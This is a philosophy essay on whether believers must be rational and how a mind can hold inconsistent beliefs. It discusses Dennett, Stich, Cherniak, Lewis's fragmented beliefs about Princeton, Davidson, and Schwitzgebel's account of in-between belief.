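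Stich's other examples work the same way. An astronaut puts his craft into a spin because he made a mistake in a hand calculation, or forgot to allow for an asteroid he could see through the window. Both explanations attribute beliefs to him along with a failure to draw the right conclusion from them. People need such explanations to excuse and blame one another, and to describe someone as absent-minded or slow. If only a perfectly rational system could have beliefs, none of these explanations would make sense.

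### Four cards

Psychologists have found errors that most people make, so a defender of Dennett can't dismiss all errors as isolated slips. The best known comes from the selection task, which Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird studied in several versions. In one version, each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Which ones do you have to turn over to find out whether this rule is true of them?

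*If a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.*

The answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. The K doesn't matter because the rule only concerns vowels, and the 4 doesn't matter because the rule allows a consonant behind an even number.

Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, reports that only five of 128 university students solved a version with the same logical structure that used circles on half-covered cards. The two most common mistakes were equivalent to choosing both A and 4, and to choosing only A. People did just as badly when the cards had letters and numbers.

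Stich thinks that the students understood the task and reasoned badly. A charitable interpreter will wonder whether they misunderstood the question, perhaps by taking "if" to mean "if and only if". But then they should have turned over all four cards, because an even number behind the K or a consonant behind the 4 would also have broken the rule, and turning over all four wasn't one of the common answers.

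They didn't reason badly about everything, though. When the rule was that a sealed envelope has a fivepenny stamp on it, 22 of 24 people got the answer right. Their logic varied with the subject, rather like that of Dennett's imaginary creature. Yet it's easy to say what they believed in each case, including the mistaken belief that they had to turn over only certain cards.

Some of the people who had chosen only one card then uncovered both that card and another they had passed over. They agreed that the second card showed the rule was false, but still insisted that they had only needed to see the first. It seems coherent to describe them as holding two beliefs that plainly conflict, although some of them may have understood "needed" in an unusual way.

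Sometimes people's errors are predictable. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people personality sketches of a man and asked how likely he was to belong to various groups. When a sketch made him seem unlikely to be a lawyer but likely to be a Republican, people judged him moderately likely to be a Republican lawyer. But he can't be more likely to be a Republican lawyer than a lawyer, because every Republican lawyer is a lawyer. Kahneman and Tversky suggested that people average the two judgements. If someone gave "lawyer" a probability of 0.1 and "Republican" 0.7, for example, they would give "Republican lawyer" 0.4, though no coherent answer could be higher than 0.1. This hypothesis predicts what people will say better than the assumption that they are rational, and it does so by attributing beliefs to them.

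As Stich reconstructs it, Dennett's early view implies that no experiment could show that people reason irrationally. On this view, inferring means forming new beliefs from old ones, and only a rational system has beliefs, so a system that seemed to infer irrationally wouldn't be inferring at all. Stich concludes that the view must be wrong, since otherwise a whole field of psychology would rest on a confusion.

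### Oscar and Otto

Still, some mistakes make us doubt that a person believes what we thought he did. Stich illustrates the difference with an example of two factory employees.

Oscar is a safety engineer whose job is to stop operations that might cause an explosion. One day there is an explosion. His data logically entailed an equation that any competent engineer would have recognised as a sign of danger. But nobody could have known that the data entailed it, because the proof depended on a theorem that a Cambridge professor discovered six months later. We can correctly describe Oscar as believing the data but not the equation, and this excuses him for not preventing the explosion.

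Otto has to memorise a list of instructions, including one to order an evacuation if the red light flashes. The light flashes and he does nothing. He might have missed it, failed to learn the list, or wanted the building to blow up. But suppose he says he knew the instruction, saw the light and was paying attention, but it never occurred to him to order the evacuation. Nobody would accept this excuse, and it's hard even to believe. We look for a hidden motive or a gap in his knowledge because we can't imagine making such a mistake ourselves.

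Oscar and Otto each failed to draw one conclusion from what they believed. If rationality meant believing every consequence of one's beliefs, they would have fallen equally short of it. But nobody could have made Oscar's inference, whereas Otto's was trivial.

Dennett had cited W. V. Quine as an ally, but Stich points out that Quine's claim was weaker. For Quine, only *obvious* inconsistency is a sign that a translation or an attribution of belief is wrong. Suppose a linguist finds that the speakers of an unfamiliar language accept every sentence of the form "q ka bu q". If she translates "ka" as "and" and "bu" as "not", they are accepting plain contradictions. It's much more likely that she has mistranslated, and that "ka" means "or". But if she needed a ten-page proof to show that forty of their beliefs about inheritance were jointly inconsistent, this would be no evidence against her translation.

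Stich explains the difference between obvious and hidden inconsistency by developing another idea of Quine's, that we interpret other people by imagining ourselves in their place. On his account, saying that someone believes that P means that he is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to assert P sincerely. Among other things, the two states must play similar roles in inference. We can attribute beliefs to the boy despite his mistake because we know that we make similar ones, but Otto's mistake puzzles us because we can't imagine making it.

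Stich's account explains why attributions of belief fail where they do, but it makes human limitations the standard. A creature that instantly saw every consequence of its beliefs would infer very differently from us, so on this account it should be harder to say what the creature believes, just as it would be if the creature were grossly irrational. Stich accepts that our ordinary talk of beliefs may not apply to exotic minds. But it seems odd that being much better than we are at logic could count against believing that it's raining.

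### The hard line and the soft line

Stich identifies two ways Dennett might deal with ordinary irrationality. On the hard line, belief requires ideal rationality, and real people come close enough that the difference rarely matters. Where they fall short, talk of beliefs becomes incoherent and we have to switch to another stance. On the soft line, we can describe imperfect intentional systems, with specified weaknesses in memory or reasoning, and test by experiment which one best predicts a given person's behaviour.

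The examples of the lemonade seller and the selection task are a problem for the hard line, because they suggest that people often depart from ideal rationality and that we can still attribute beliefs to them perfectly well. Dennett's argument from evolution might help the hard line. He argues that natural selection favours animals with true beliefs, and that methods that generally produce true beliefs are rational, so evolved creatures should be mostly rational.

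Stich rejects both premises. John Garcia and his colleagues gave rats distinctively flavoured food or water and then made them ill with radiation. After a single episode, the rats avoided the flavour. Rats in other laboratories did so even when the radiation came twelve hours after the meal. If the rats believed that the food had made them ill, they were wrong. Blaming food for later illness could easily be wrong most of the time in the wild too and still be a useful method. If one suspect food in ten is really poisonous, a rat that avoids all ten is wrong about nine, but it loses only nine meals and avoids a food that might have killed it. Even a method that usually gives true answers may be logically invalid and succeed only because the circumstances in which it fails are rare.

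One could save the argument by defining rationality as whatever natural selection favours. But then we could no longer use logic and decision theory to work out what a rational creature should believe. We would have to study its body, environment and history in detail before we could predict anything from the intentional stance, and the appeal of that stance was that it let us skip such work.

The soft line is more plausible, but in 1971 Dennett had doubts about it. He compares a theory of belief that permits some level of error to chess with an "Official Tolerance Rule", under which a game with no more than *k* illegal moves counts as legal. Suppose the average game in some population of poor players contains three illegal moves that neither player notices. These players are still playing chess and breaking its rules, rather than playing a different game that allows three illegal moves.

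This is a good reason not to write human errors into the rules of logic. But the example also supports the soft line, because these people are still playing chess despite their illegal moves. The rules determine which moves are legal, but not how closely someone must follow them to be playing chess. Similarly, logic could determine what follows from a person's beliefs without anyone having to obey it perfectly to have beliefs.

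Stich prefers the soft line to the hard one but thinks it still relies too much on an ideal that nobody has explained. He asks whether Descartes should have believed his theory of vortices, and whether a frog, when a fly passes, should believe that there is an insect there, only that there is food, or just that flicking its tongue will put something tasty in its mouth. He suspects that in most cases we have no idea what such questions mean, and if so, we can hardly be using the answers as a standard.

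Dennett (1981), in *Making Sense of Ourselves*, replied by taking both lines. We can treat someone who seems irrational as an approximation to an ideally rational believer, or as rational by a less demanding standard, such as what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, which means settling for an answer that is good enough. If we accept the less demanding standard, we concede that a believer needn't be completely consistent or see every consequence of what he believes, so Oscar is no longer a difficulty. But the claim that believers must be rational then becomes much weaker, unless there is some limit to how far the standard can drop.

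### Some inferences, but not all

Christopher Cherniak tried to describe such a limit in *Minimal Rationality* (1986). According to him, a believer must make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences from her beliefs that seem appropriate given what she wants. She must also sometimes remove some of the inconsistencies that arise among her beliefs.

His argument against requiring more is that no physical system could manage it. One way to check a set of beliefs for consistency is to draw up a truth table, which has a line for every combination of truth and falsity among the basic propositions. The beliefs are consistent if at least one line makes them all true. Take someone who believes P, "if P then Q" and not-Q:

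| P | Q | If P then Q | Not-Q | All three beliefs true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false | no |
| true | false | false | true | no |
| false | true | true | false | no |
| false | false | true | true | no |

No line of the truth table makes all three beliefs true, so they are inconsistent. A table for two propositions needs only four lines, but each further proposition doubles the number, so *n* independent propositions need 2ⁿ lines. Ten propositions need 1,024 lines, and twenty need over a million.

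Cherniak imagines a computer that checks each line of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton, and that has been running for twenty billion years, then a common estimate of the age of the universe. He says that 138 independent propositions would be too many for it. His arithmetic is right. Light crosses a proton about 10⁻¹⁵ metres wide in about 3.3 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds, and twenty billion years is about 6.3 × 10¹⁷ seconds, so the computer could check about 1.9 × 10⁴¹ lines. That is just enough for 137 propositions, which need about 1.7 × 10⁴¹ lines, but not for 138, which need twice as many. With more recent figures for the proton (1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres) and the universe (13.8 billion years), the computer would fail at 136. A computer a million times faster could handle only about twenty more propositions.

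People have far more than 138 beliefs, so nobody can check them all this way. But the argument doesn't show that everyone is inconsistent, since a careful or lucky person might never form contradictory beliefs. There are quicker methods for many sets of beliefs, though nobody has found one that is quick for every set. If the 138 propositions fell into 23 unrelated groups of six, 23 tables of 64 lines each would be enough, or 1,472 lines in all. Keeping beliefs in separate groups makes checking much easier, but contradictions between groups can then go unnoticed.

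So having beliefs can't require guaranteeing that they are consistent. But the "some" in Cherniak's condition still excludes a man who has learned to say yes to a thousand sentences in a language he doesn't understand and who never draws a conclusion from any of them. Dennett similarly says that a neurological theory which predicted every sentence a person would accept might have identified only "assent-inducers", not beliefs. A system that merely stores sentences and repeats them when asked also fails Cherniak's condition.

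Taken literally, though, "some" requires only one sound conclusion in a person's whole life. Cherniak obviously wants more than that, but he gives no number, and any number would be arbitrary. This vagueness isn't a serious objection by itself, because "bald" has no exact boundary either, and some people are definitely bald.

A bigger problem is that counting inferences doesn't distinguish Oscar from Otto, who each missed one. They differ in how easy the missed inference was. Cherniak therefore adds what he calls a theory of feasible inferences, which ranks inferences by how difficult they are for a given kind of thinker. This ranking has to come from psychology rather than logic, because in the selection task the same inference was easy with stamps and hard with letters and numbers. The prediction about the mouse depends on psychology too, because if we knew only that the mouse made *some*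 appropriate inferences, the one about the cat might not be among them.

We can guess the ranking for other people from what we find easy ourselves, as Stich suggests. With an unfamiliar kind of creature, we would have to work out both what it believes and what it finds easy from the same behaviour. Minimal rationality doesn't solve this problem, but under it no single contradiction or missed conclusion proves that a system has no beliefs. If Otto ignores the red light once, we can explain it as an extraordinary lapse. But if he sees it flash every morning, recites the instruction correctly and never orders an evacuation, and we can find no contrary motive, we will start to wonder whether he believes the instruction or has only learned to repeat it.

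## Can one mind hold contradictory beliefs?

Lewis thought he had once overlooked a contradiction because he kept the conflicting beliefs in separate groups. His account has become a popular explanation of how people can hold inconsistent beliefs. It also fixes a problem with a standard formal model of belief, which implies that anyone who believes a contradiction believes everything.

### Belief as a set of possible worlds

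A possible world is a complete way things might be, down to the last detail. Philosophers often model what someone believes as the set of worlds she hasn't ruled out. Before Nora looks outside, her set contains some worlds where it's raining and some where it's dry. Once she sees the rain, only the rainy ones are left. On this model a proposition is also a set of worlds, namely those where it is true. If B is the believer's set, then:

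She believes P if and only if B ⊆ P.

In other words, P has to be true in every world she hasn't ruled out. Suppose she believes both P and "if P then Q". Both are true in every world she hasn't ruled out, and Q is true wherever both are, so she believes Q too. By the same reasoning, she believes everything that can be proved from her beliefs, however long the proof. Since the truths of logic and mathematics are true in every possible world, she also believes all of those. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. It would mean that Ines, calmly making breakfast, already believed she was going to miss her train, and that Oscar believed his equation six months before anyone could have derived it.

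Contradictory beliefs cause a worse problem. No world makes both P and not-P true, so someone who believes both has ruled out every world, and B is the empty set. The empty set is a subset of every set, so she believes every proposition. If she had contradictory beliefs about the day of her dentist's appointment, she would also believe that the earth is flat. Her actions would be unpredictable too. We normally expect people to act in ways that would satisfy their desires in all the worlds they haven't ruled out, but when no such worlds remain, every action meets that condition.

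### Nassau Street

Lewis describes his own case in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He used to believe three things about Princeton:

- N: Nassau Street runs roughly east–west.
- R: The railroad nearby runs roughly north–south.
- L: The street and the railroad are roughly parallel.

By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees. If N and R are both true, the street is at most 20 degrees off an east–west line and the railroad at most 20 degrees off a north–south line. Those lines are 90 degrees apart, so the street and the railroad differ by at least 90 − 20 − 20 = 50 degrees. But L allows a difference of at most 20. So no world makes all three true:

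N ∩ R ∩ L = ∅

Any two of them are consistent, though, and Lewis thought that his beliefs had come in two overlapping fragments. Leaving out everything else he believed, they were:

F₁ = N ∩ L (both run roughly east–west)

F₂ = R ∩ L (both run roughly north–south)

Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, imagines how such a person would behave. Asked which way is north, he points across the street when he is on Nassau Street and along the tracks when he is on the train. Wherever he is, he expects the street and the railroad to be parallel, and he walks at right angles to them to get from one to the other. F₁ explains what he does on the street and F₂ explains what he does on the train. L is in both fragments, so it affects what he does everywhere.

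Lewis counts a proposition as believed if at least one fragment makes it true. He therefore believed N, R and L separately but not their conjunction, because no fragment made all three true. On this view, someone can believe P and believe Q without believing "P and Q". Inferences from a single premise are still safe, because the premise and its consequences lie in the same fragment, but an inference that combines premises from different fragments may lead to a conclusion the person doesn't believe. When Lewis put the fragments together, he kept L, gave up N and R, and decided that the street and the railroad both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

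He also acknowledged a stricter way of counting beliefs, on which a person believes only what is true in *every* fragment. By that standard he had believed L, but neither N nor R. So whether he had inconsistent beliefs depends partly on how we count, although people who count differently can still agree about which way he would have pointed.

The three beliefs don't by themselves determine how they divide into fragments. Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, tells a similar story about a man called Magellan, who keeps the beliefs corresponding to N and R together and the one corresponding to L apart. Magellan sometimes gives directions that would be right if his two streets were at right angles, and sometimes directions that would be right if they were parallel. Lewis, as Egan describes him, would never give directions of the first kind. To find out how someone's beliefs divide, we have to know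 which ones he uses together.

### Why not one inconsistent set?

A simpler repair would be to keep a single set of worlds but let it include impossible ones, in which contradictions are true. Lewis's set would then contain worlds where N, R and L all hold, so it wouldn't be empty.

Egan objects that this description doesn't fit Lewis. In some situations Lewis acted like someone with one sensible picture of the town, and in others like someone with a different sensible picture. It's hard even to say how a person guided by both at once would act. Someone who thought Princeton was geometrically impossible might have chosen directions at random or read up on exotic geometries, but Lewis did neither.

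The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar point about a chess player who overlooks an easy checkmate. The player doesn't seem to have had in mind an impossible situation in which his move was safe, such as one where his opponent's bishop can't move, or one where it can but the attack isn't a threat. Schwarz thinks the player's problem is access rather than ignorance, since he knew everything he needed to see the checkmate coming.

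### What information is available for

Robert Stalnaker developed a version of fragmentation in *Inquiry* (1984). On his account, the dispositions a person has at one time can come from several belief states, and she believes that P if any one of them entails P. Egan retells one of Stalnaker's later examples, about a shrewd but inarticulate chess player whom Egan calls Ron. Ron plays expert chess while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their games. Unlike Lewis, Ron uses two fragments in the same place at the same time, one to move his pieces and another to talk, so a list of when and where each fragment is active wouldn't tell us which one guides which action.

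Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, therefore describe a believer with a table that pairs each kind of choice or task with the information she can use in it. They ask whether any English word ends in "mt". Many people are stumped, although they have known the word "dreamt" and its spelling since childhood. A table for such a person might look like this:

| What someone asks her | Information she can use at once |
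|---|---|
| Is "dreamt" an English word, and how do you spell it? | "Dreamt" is an English word that ends in "mt" |
| Which English word ends in "mt"? | Nothing relevant |

Elga and Rayo think she doesn't learn anything new about English when she gets the answer. The information in the first row becomes available in the second. They compare this with the reverse phone books that hackers prized in the early 1980s, which listed subscribers by number instead of by name. An ordinary phone book contained the same information but was almost useless for finding the name that went with a number.

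One could reply that she doesn't believe anything about "dreamt" until somebody mentions it, and that the question produces the belief. But then something must explain why she answers so quickly and easily. If a memory explains this, we still have to say which questions bring the memory back, and the table contains that information.

The table also gives more information than a statement that someone believes two contradictory things. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups, but who helps a police artist sketch a fat man with no beard. A second witness does the reverse. We could say that each witness believes both that the culprit had a beard and that he didn't, yet in the same task they would point the police towards different men. We can tell the witnesses apart only by saying which belief guides which task.

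Elga and Rayo prefer a rule of thumb based on Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism, on which we should credit a person with a belief if her table predicts enough of the behaviour that people regard as typical of that belief. Stalnaker, by contrast, says that she believes whatever appears in some row of the table. On Elga and Rayo's rule, the witness may have no straightforward belief about the beard, though a detective could still use her table to work out what to expect from her.

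### How much logic is left?

Fragmentation explains some cases in which people miss a consequence of their beliefs, as well as cases in which their beliefs contradict each other. A friend of Egan's was watching a film when a thunderstorm cut the power to the house. The friend thought, "I'll just go check my email," and went upstairs to turn on the computer. The friend knew that the power was out and that computers need electricity, but wasn't using both beliefs when deciding what to do.

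But fragmentation doesn't get rid of logical omniscience. Each fragment is still a set of possible worlds, so it contains every consequence of the beliefs in it. If all of Oscar's data were in one fragment, that fragment also contained the equation. No way of dividing up beliefs can leave someone ignorant of a mathematical theorem, because the theorem is true in every world and therefore in every fragment.

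Stalnaker answers that someone who doubts a theorem really doubts whether a certain sentence expresses a truth. The sentence could express a falsehood in some worlds, because people there might use the words differently. But suppose she knows what each word means and how the grammar combines them. Those facts entail that the sentence expresses a truth, so she again shouldn't be able to doubt it, unless her knowledge of them is also split between fragments. It's hard to believe that everyone stuck on a proof has split up her knowledge of her own language in this way.

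In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), Elga and Rayo represent a state of mind by a family of credence functions, one for each kind of choice. Each function must respect the logic that is obvious in that situation, and more becomes obvious as the person's attention shifts. She can then ask what would be most useful to think about next. On this theory, a rational person is competent at logic and often works to unify her beliefs, but she needn't see all their consequences. The theory is similar to Cherniak's minimal rationality, but adds an account of when it's worth thinking further.

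Unifying a person's beliefs isn't always an improvement. Egan argues that if some of them come from an unreliable source, keeping those separate can stop them from introducing errors into the rest. A philosophy student who becomes convinced that nothing causes anything may be better off not relying on that belief when she plays billiards.

### Davidson's partitioned mind

Davidson wanted to divide the mind for a different reason. According to his principle of charity, believers have to be mostly consistent, but people also deceive themselves and act against their own judgement. "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982, reprinted in *Problems of Rationality*, 2004) takes an example from Freud. A man in a park moves a branch from the path to a hedge so that nobody will trip over it. On his way home he thinks the branch may be sticking out of the hedge, so he gets off the tram, goes back and returns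 it to the path. Davidson supposes that the man also judged that, all things considered, going back wasn't worth the trouble. The man had a reason to go back but, in his own judgement, a better reason to stay on the tram, and Davidson divides the mind to explain how he could ignore the better one.

Davidson holds that the mind contains several semi-independent structures of beliefs, desires and memories. Within one structure, the mental states that cause a belief or an action are normally also reasons for it, but a state in one structure can cause a state in another without being a reason for it. Suppose a shopkeeper has seen from his accounts that his business is failing, and his dread of failure makes him believe that it's doing well. The dread causes this belief but isn't evidence for it. He now believes that the business is failing and also believes that it isn't, but he doesn't believe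 the contradiction that it is both failing and not failing. Davidson thinks we can make sense of someone holding two contradictory beliefs, provided that something keeps them apart, but not of someone believing an outright contradiction.

Lewis needed only to put his beliefs about Princeton together to correct them. The shopkeeper has a motive for not putting his own beliefs together. We should expect him to avoid his accountant and to get annoyed when his wife mentions the bills, whereas Lewis would presumably have welcomed a street map.

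Critics such as Sartre have objected that dividing a mind in this way turns each part into a little person, who deceives the others and takes over responsibility from the real person. Davidson doesn't think a part has to be an agent, because he draws the boundaries where one mental state causes another without being a reason for it.

*Davidson on rationality and irrationality* (1999) raises another objection, that the divided mind is inconsistent with Davidson's own holism. He holds that what a belief is about depends on its place among many other beliefs. If the shopkeeper's two structures had nothing in common, it would be hard to say that both contained beliefs about the same shop. So they must overlap a great deal, as Lewis's two fragments did. But the more beliefs they share, the more we need to explain why those beliefs don't lead the shopkeeper to notice the contradiction.

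### Maps and sentences

Frank Ramsey called belief a map by which we steer. Lewis believed that the street ran east–west, that the railroad ran north–south, and that the two were parallel. No single map could show all three beliefs, but he could write them down as three sentences. If minds store beliefs as sentences, as Fodor thought, we should expect inconsistencies when those sentences aren't checked against each other.

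Maps have a different advantage in that one change can update many beliefs. If Lewis rotates the railroad on his map, its angle to every street changes at once, whereas if he replaces a sentence about the railroad, he has to work out the consequences for his other sentences one by one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people do seem to update many beliefs together without effort, which favours maps. But someone who stores beliefs as maps can have inconsistent beliefs only if he has several maps. Much of the information will then be repeated, and he will need a way to relate the maps to each other. Egan, following Seth Yalcin, calls such a collection an atlas.

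Fragmentation is still needed if beliefs are stored sentences. A list containing N, R and L shows that Lewis was inconsistent, but not why he pointed across the street in one place and along the tracks in another. To explain that, a defender of sentences also has to say which ones he consulted on which occasions. If beliefs are maps, however, the contradiction itself shows that there must be more than one.

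### Can fragments fit anything?

Suppose a man answers forty yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. If we divide his mind into forty fragments, one for each question, we can describe every answer as the sincere expression of a consistent belief. We could do the same for any of the 2⁴⁰ (more than a trillion) ways he could have answered. A theory that allows this redescribes his answers as beliefs without explaining them.

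Elga and Rayo reply that a good table's rows must be fine-grained enough to account for as much of the person's rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to describe that behaviour systematically. Lewis's behaviour is easy to describe this way. Once he has pointed north on the street and again on the train, two fragments are enough to predict where he'll point in each place the next time and where he'll expect the sun to set. By contrast, we can't predict the coin-tosser's fortieth answer from his first 39. Nobody has given an exact rule for balancing fit against simplicity, and hard cases will remain, but scientists face the same problem when they decide how complicated a curve to draw through their data.

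Norby's deeper objection is that fragments don't help us predict behaviour. Fragmentation theorists say that if you believe P, you will act as if P is true whenever the fragment containing that belief is active. If "active" just means that the fragment is guiding what you do, the claim is only that you act as if P is true when you act as if P is true. The theorist could instead specify the circumstances in which the fragment is active, such as being on the train. Norby replies that we could then predict what you do from the circumstances, without mentioning fragments.

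This would be right if each belief became available in its own circumstances. Norby argues that memory works rather like this. Someone may fail to recall the capital of Oregon until she sees the letters "Sal", and the same hint may not help her recall other things, even from the same memory system. But a fragment is supposed to be a *group* of beliefs that become available together and combine in inference. If Lewis uses R on the train, he should also use L and conclude that Nassau Street runs north–south. We could check this by asking him. We could also tell him on the train that the tracks really run northeast, and see whether he changes his answers the next time he's on the street. If his beliefs don't become available in groups, Norby is right that talk of fragments adds nothing to a list of beliefs and the cues that retrieve them.

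Norby also objects that acting as if P is true in *some* circumstances isn't enough for belief. If a friend says that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat, you may go along with this to keep the conversation moving, though you know the tooth isn't gold. You are acting as if it were, but you don't believe it is. This is a serious problem for the rule that a person believes whatever is in any of her fragments. It's less serious for Elga and Rayo, who require enough of the behaviour typical of the belief. If a policeman asked you for a description of the man, you wouldn't say he had a gold tooth, whereas Lewis would have told a policeman that Nassau Street ran east–west.

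Egan mentions Joseph Bendana and Eric Mandelbaum, who would limit the number of fragments by requiring them to correspond to the way the mind actually stores its representations. This looks right in some cases. Elga and Rayo describe a patient with brain damage, D.F., who couldn't say how a slot was angled or turn a card to match it, but turned the card correctly when she posted it through the slot. Mel Goodale and David Milner, who studied her, attribute such cases to two visual systems in the brain. Here the two rows of the table correspond to two mechanisms.

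But the person who can't think of "dreamt" may have only one memory of the word, which some questions retrieve and others don't. Elga and Rayo therefore leave mechanisms out of their definition. They want to say that two drinkers in a bar full of aliens can have the same information available for the same purpose, even if their brains have nothing in common. As a result, they have to identify the fragments from behaviour alone, and when two tables fit the behaviour equally well and are equally simple, they have no further grounds for choosing between them. Bendana and Mandelbaum could look for the answer in the brain, but if they found a single store there, they would have to say that the believer had no fragments, even if his behaviour divided neatly in two.

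## What does someone believe when their words and actions disagree?

Lewis acted on one belief about Princeton in the street and another on the train. It's harder to say what people believe when they sincerely assert something and, in the same situation, act as if it were false. They might believe what they say, or what their actions suggest. They might also hold both beliefs, shift between them, or be somewhere between believing and not believing.

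### Juliet and the Skywalk

Schwitzgebel imagines Juliet, a white American philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence and finds the case for equality compelling. She has often argued for it, vehemently and sincerely. But when she looks at a new class, some students seem brighter to her than others, and the black students never do. An excellent essay surprises her more if a black student wrote it, although her black students write excellent essays as often as anyone else. This bias affects her grading. When she helps to choose an office manager, she needs more evidence to be convinced that a black applicant is intelligent. She may know this and try to correct it, but she can't always be vigilant.

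The second case takes place on the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway about 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. Albahari (2013), in *Alief or belief?*, compares two visitors who judge it perfectly safe. Sally walks out with butterflies in her stomach and sweaty palms, and feels proud of herself. Fiona has a phobia of heights. She won't step onto the glass, and would be terrified if she found herself on it.

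Fiona would bet heavily that the glass will hold, so she isn't simply unsure about the engineering. Someone who thought there was a one in ten chance of the glass breaking would be sensible to stay off it, but they wouldn't make that bet.

### Words or actions?

Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler think people in such cases believe what they sincerely judge to be true. They place belief in the part of the mind that responds to evidence and argument. Juliet formed her opinion by reading the research and would presumably revise it if the research changed, whereas her surprise at good essays persists however many she reads. Zimmerman also points out that we don't treat absent-minded people as if they believed something false. If a man carries his rubbish to where the bin used to be, it would be silly to call him ignorant or argue with him about where the bin is now.

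In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne rejects this view and favours an account based on action. For David Hunter, who also emphasises action, to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in ways that would achieve one's goals if it were true. This suggests that Juliet believes black people are less intelligent but disowns the belief, much as a smoker might want a cigarette and wish she didn't. This verdict gives Juliet's students and job applicants the information they most need about her, and Schwitzgebel says he would lean towards it if he had to choose between the two. But the verdict leaves out her arguments, her considered view of the evidence and her shock at openly racist remarks.

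He objects that both verdicts separate reasoning from habit too sharply. Habits often respond to evidence. When he starts parking in a new place, for example, he soon walks towards it without thinking. Explicit opinions can also resist evidence. Jenson (2015), in *The Belief Illusion*, describes a study in which people tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The experimenters told some of them, at random, that they had got 24 out of 25 right, and told others that they had got only ten. The experimenters then admitted that the scores were made up, but the people given high scores still thought they had done better than others and would do so again.

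Gendler could reply that an opinion *ought* to change with the evidence, even if it sometimes doesn't. That seems right, but we also criticise Juliet for being surprised by good essays when she has read so many. If what makes something a belief is that we can criticise it for not changing with the evidence, it isn't clear that Juliet's words show what she believes better than her reactions do.

### Alief

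If Sally believes that the Skywalk is safe, something else must explain her trembling. Gendler (2008), in *Alief and Belief*, attributes the trembling to an alief, a mental state that links a representation, a feeling and a tendency to behave in a certain way. On the Skywalk, Sally's alief is roughly "Long way down! Dangerous! Get off!"

A belief that the glass might break would make Sally leave only if she also wanted to avoid falling, whereas an alief already includes an impulse to leave. Gendler thinks aliefs come from evolution or habit and respond to how things look, which explains why Sally can't stop trembling by reminding herself that the glass is strong.

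Alief is a plausible explanation of the trembling, but it seems less suited to Juliet, because she forms opinions about whether an essay is good or an applicant is clever, and she acts on them. Jenson argues that if an alief explains what people do in such cases, it does what beliefs are supposed to do. Calling only the other state a "belief" would then need further justification.

### Both at once, or one after the other?

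Perhaps Juliet has both beliefs. Brie Gertler seems to take this view of similar cases, and *Belief, willpower, and implicit bias* describes a version on which an unconscious belief guides a person's unreflective behaviour and a conscious one guides her planned actions. Schwitzgebel thinks it's merely confusing to say that Juliet believes both things unless we add in which respects she acts like an egalitarian and in which she doesn't. Once we have added this, he thinks we learn nothing more by attributing contradictory beliefs to her. This is a fair criticism of the bare claim that she believes both. But the version with two kinds of belief also predicts that she will be less biased when she deliberates, and we could test that.

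Darrell Rowbottom suggests that people like Juliet change their degree of belief with the context. This explanation works best for another of Schwitzgebel's characters, Ben, who reads in an email that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. The next two mornings, he drives towards it anyway. It's natural to say that he believes the email when he reads it but has forgotten about the closure by the time he is driving.

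But Juliet should still have a belief about race and intelligence while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about neither, since most beliefs are standing beliefs, which people keep when they aren't thinking about them. She can also have both reactions at once. For example, she might undervalue a black student's essay on racial equality while agreeing with its conclusion.

### Matching a stereotype in part

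Schwitzgebel's own verdict is that Juliet is in between. It depends on a theory that Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, sets out using the belief that there is beer in the fridge. People associate many dispositions with this belief:

- Behavioural: going to the fridge if one wants a beer, or offering a beer to a thirsty guest.
- Phenomenal (concerning conscious experience): feeling surprised if the fridge turns out to contain no beer.
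- Cognitive: concluding that there is beer in the house.

Together, these dispositions form the belief's dispositional stereotype. No single one is necessary or sufficient for the belief. To believe that there is beer in the fridge is to match the stereotype closely enough and in the right respects, and what counts as "enough" and "right" depends on context.

People sometimes fail to act on a belief for reasons that don't count against their having it. Joe may believe there is beer in his fridge, for example, and not offer his guest one because he is stingy. But suppose Joe knows that his fridge is full of Budweiser and doesn't know that Budweiser is a beer. He won't go to the fridge for a beer or conclude that there is beer in the house, though he will do both as soon as somebody tells him what Budweiser is. Until then, it's unclear whether he believes there is beer in the fridge.

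Juliet's failures to match are too varied to excuse in this way, because they affect her grading, her feelings and her conclusions about particular people. Schwitzgebel compares her to a man who is five foot eleven. For some purposes we can simply say that he is or isn't tall, but it's more informative to give his height. Similarly, we can say that Juliet believes in equality if we want to know which side she'll take in a debate, but a black student advising another about whether to take her class can fairly say that she doesn't. To describe her fully, we have to say how she behaves in each kind of situation.

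He doesn't apply this verdict to everyone whose words and reactions differ. In a note, he says that a man trembling on a high glass floor still believes that it will hold him, because only a narrow range of his reactions conflicts with that belief. But he thinks that Ben *knows* that the bridge is closed while being in between believing and not believing it. Most philosophers would find that combination strange, since they think that knowing something requires believing it.

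Schwitzgebel also has a practical reason for his view. If sincere judgement were enough for belief, people could too easily assure themselves that they had no prejudiced beliefs. This is a good reason to want a word that covers both what people say and how they live. It doesn't show that "belief" already has that meaning, but Schwitzgebel doesn't think there is a deeper fact that makes one theory of belief correct. He thinks we should choose between them partly by our values.

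### A different verdict for each case

Albahari holds that either sincere judgement or the right pattern of action and feeling can be enough for belief. She thinks philosophers are wrong to look for one verdict that fits everyone whose words and actions disagree.

Albahari's argument about judgement begins with a visitor who has no fear of heights. He says that the Skywalk is safe, bets on it and draws the obvious conclusions, and we explain all this by saying that he believes it's safe. Fiona makes the same statements, bets and inferences, so Albahari thinks it would be inconsistent to deny that she has the same belief. Albahari argues that the right sort of behaviour must also be enough for belief, because animals such as a hungry cat have beliefs without making reflective judgements.

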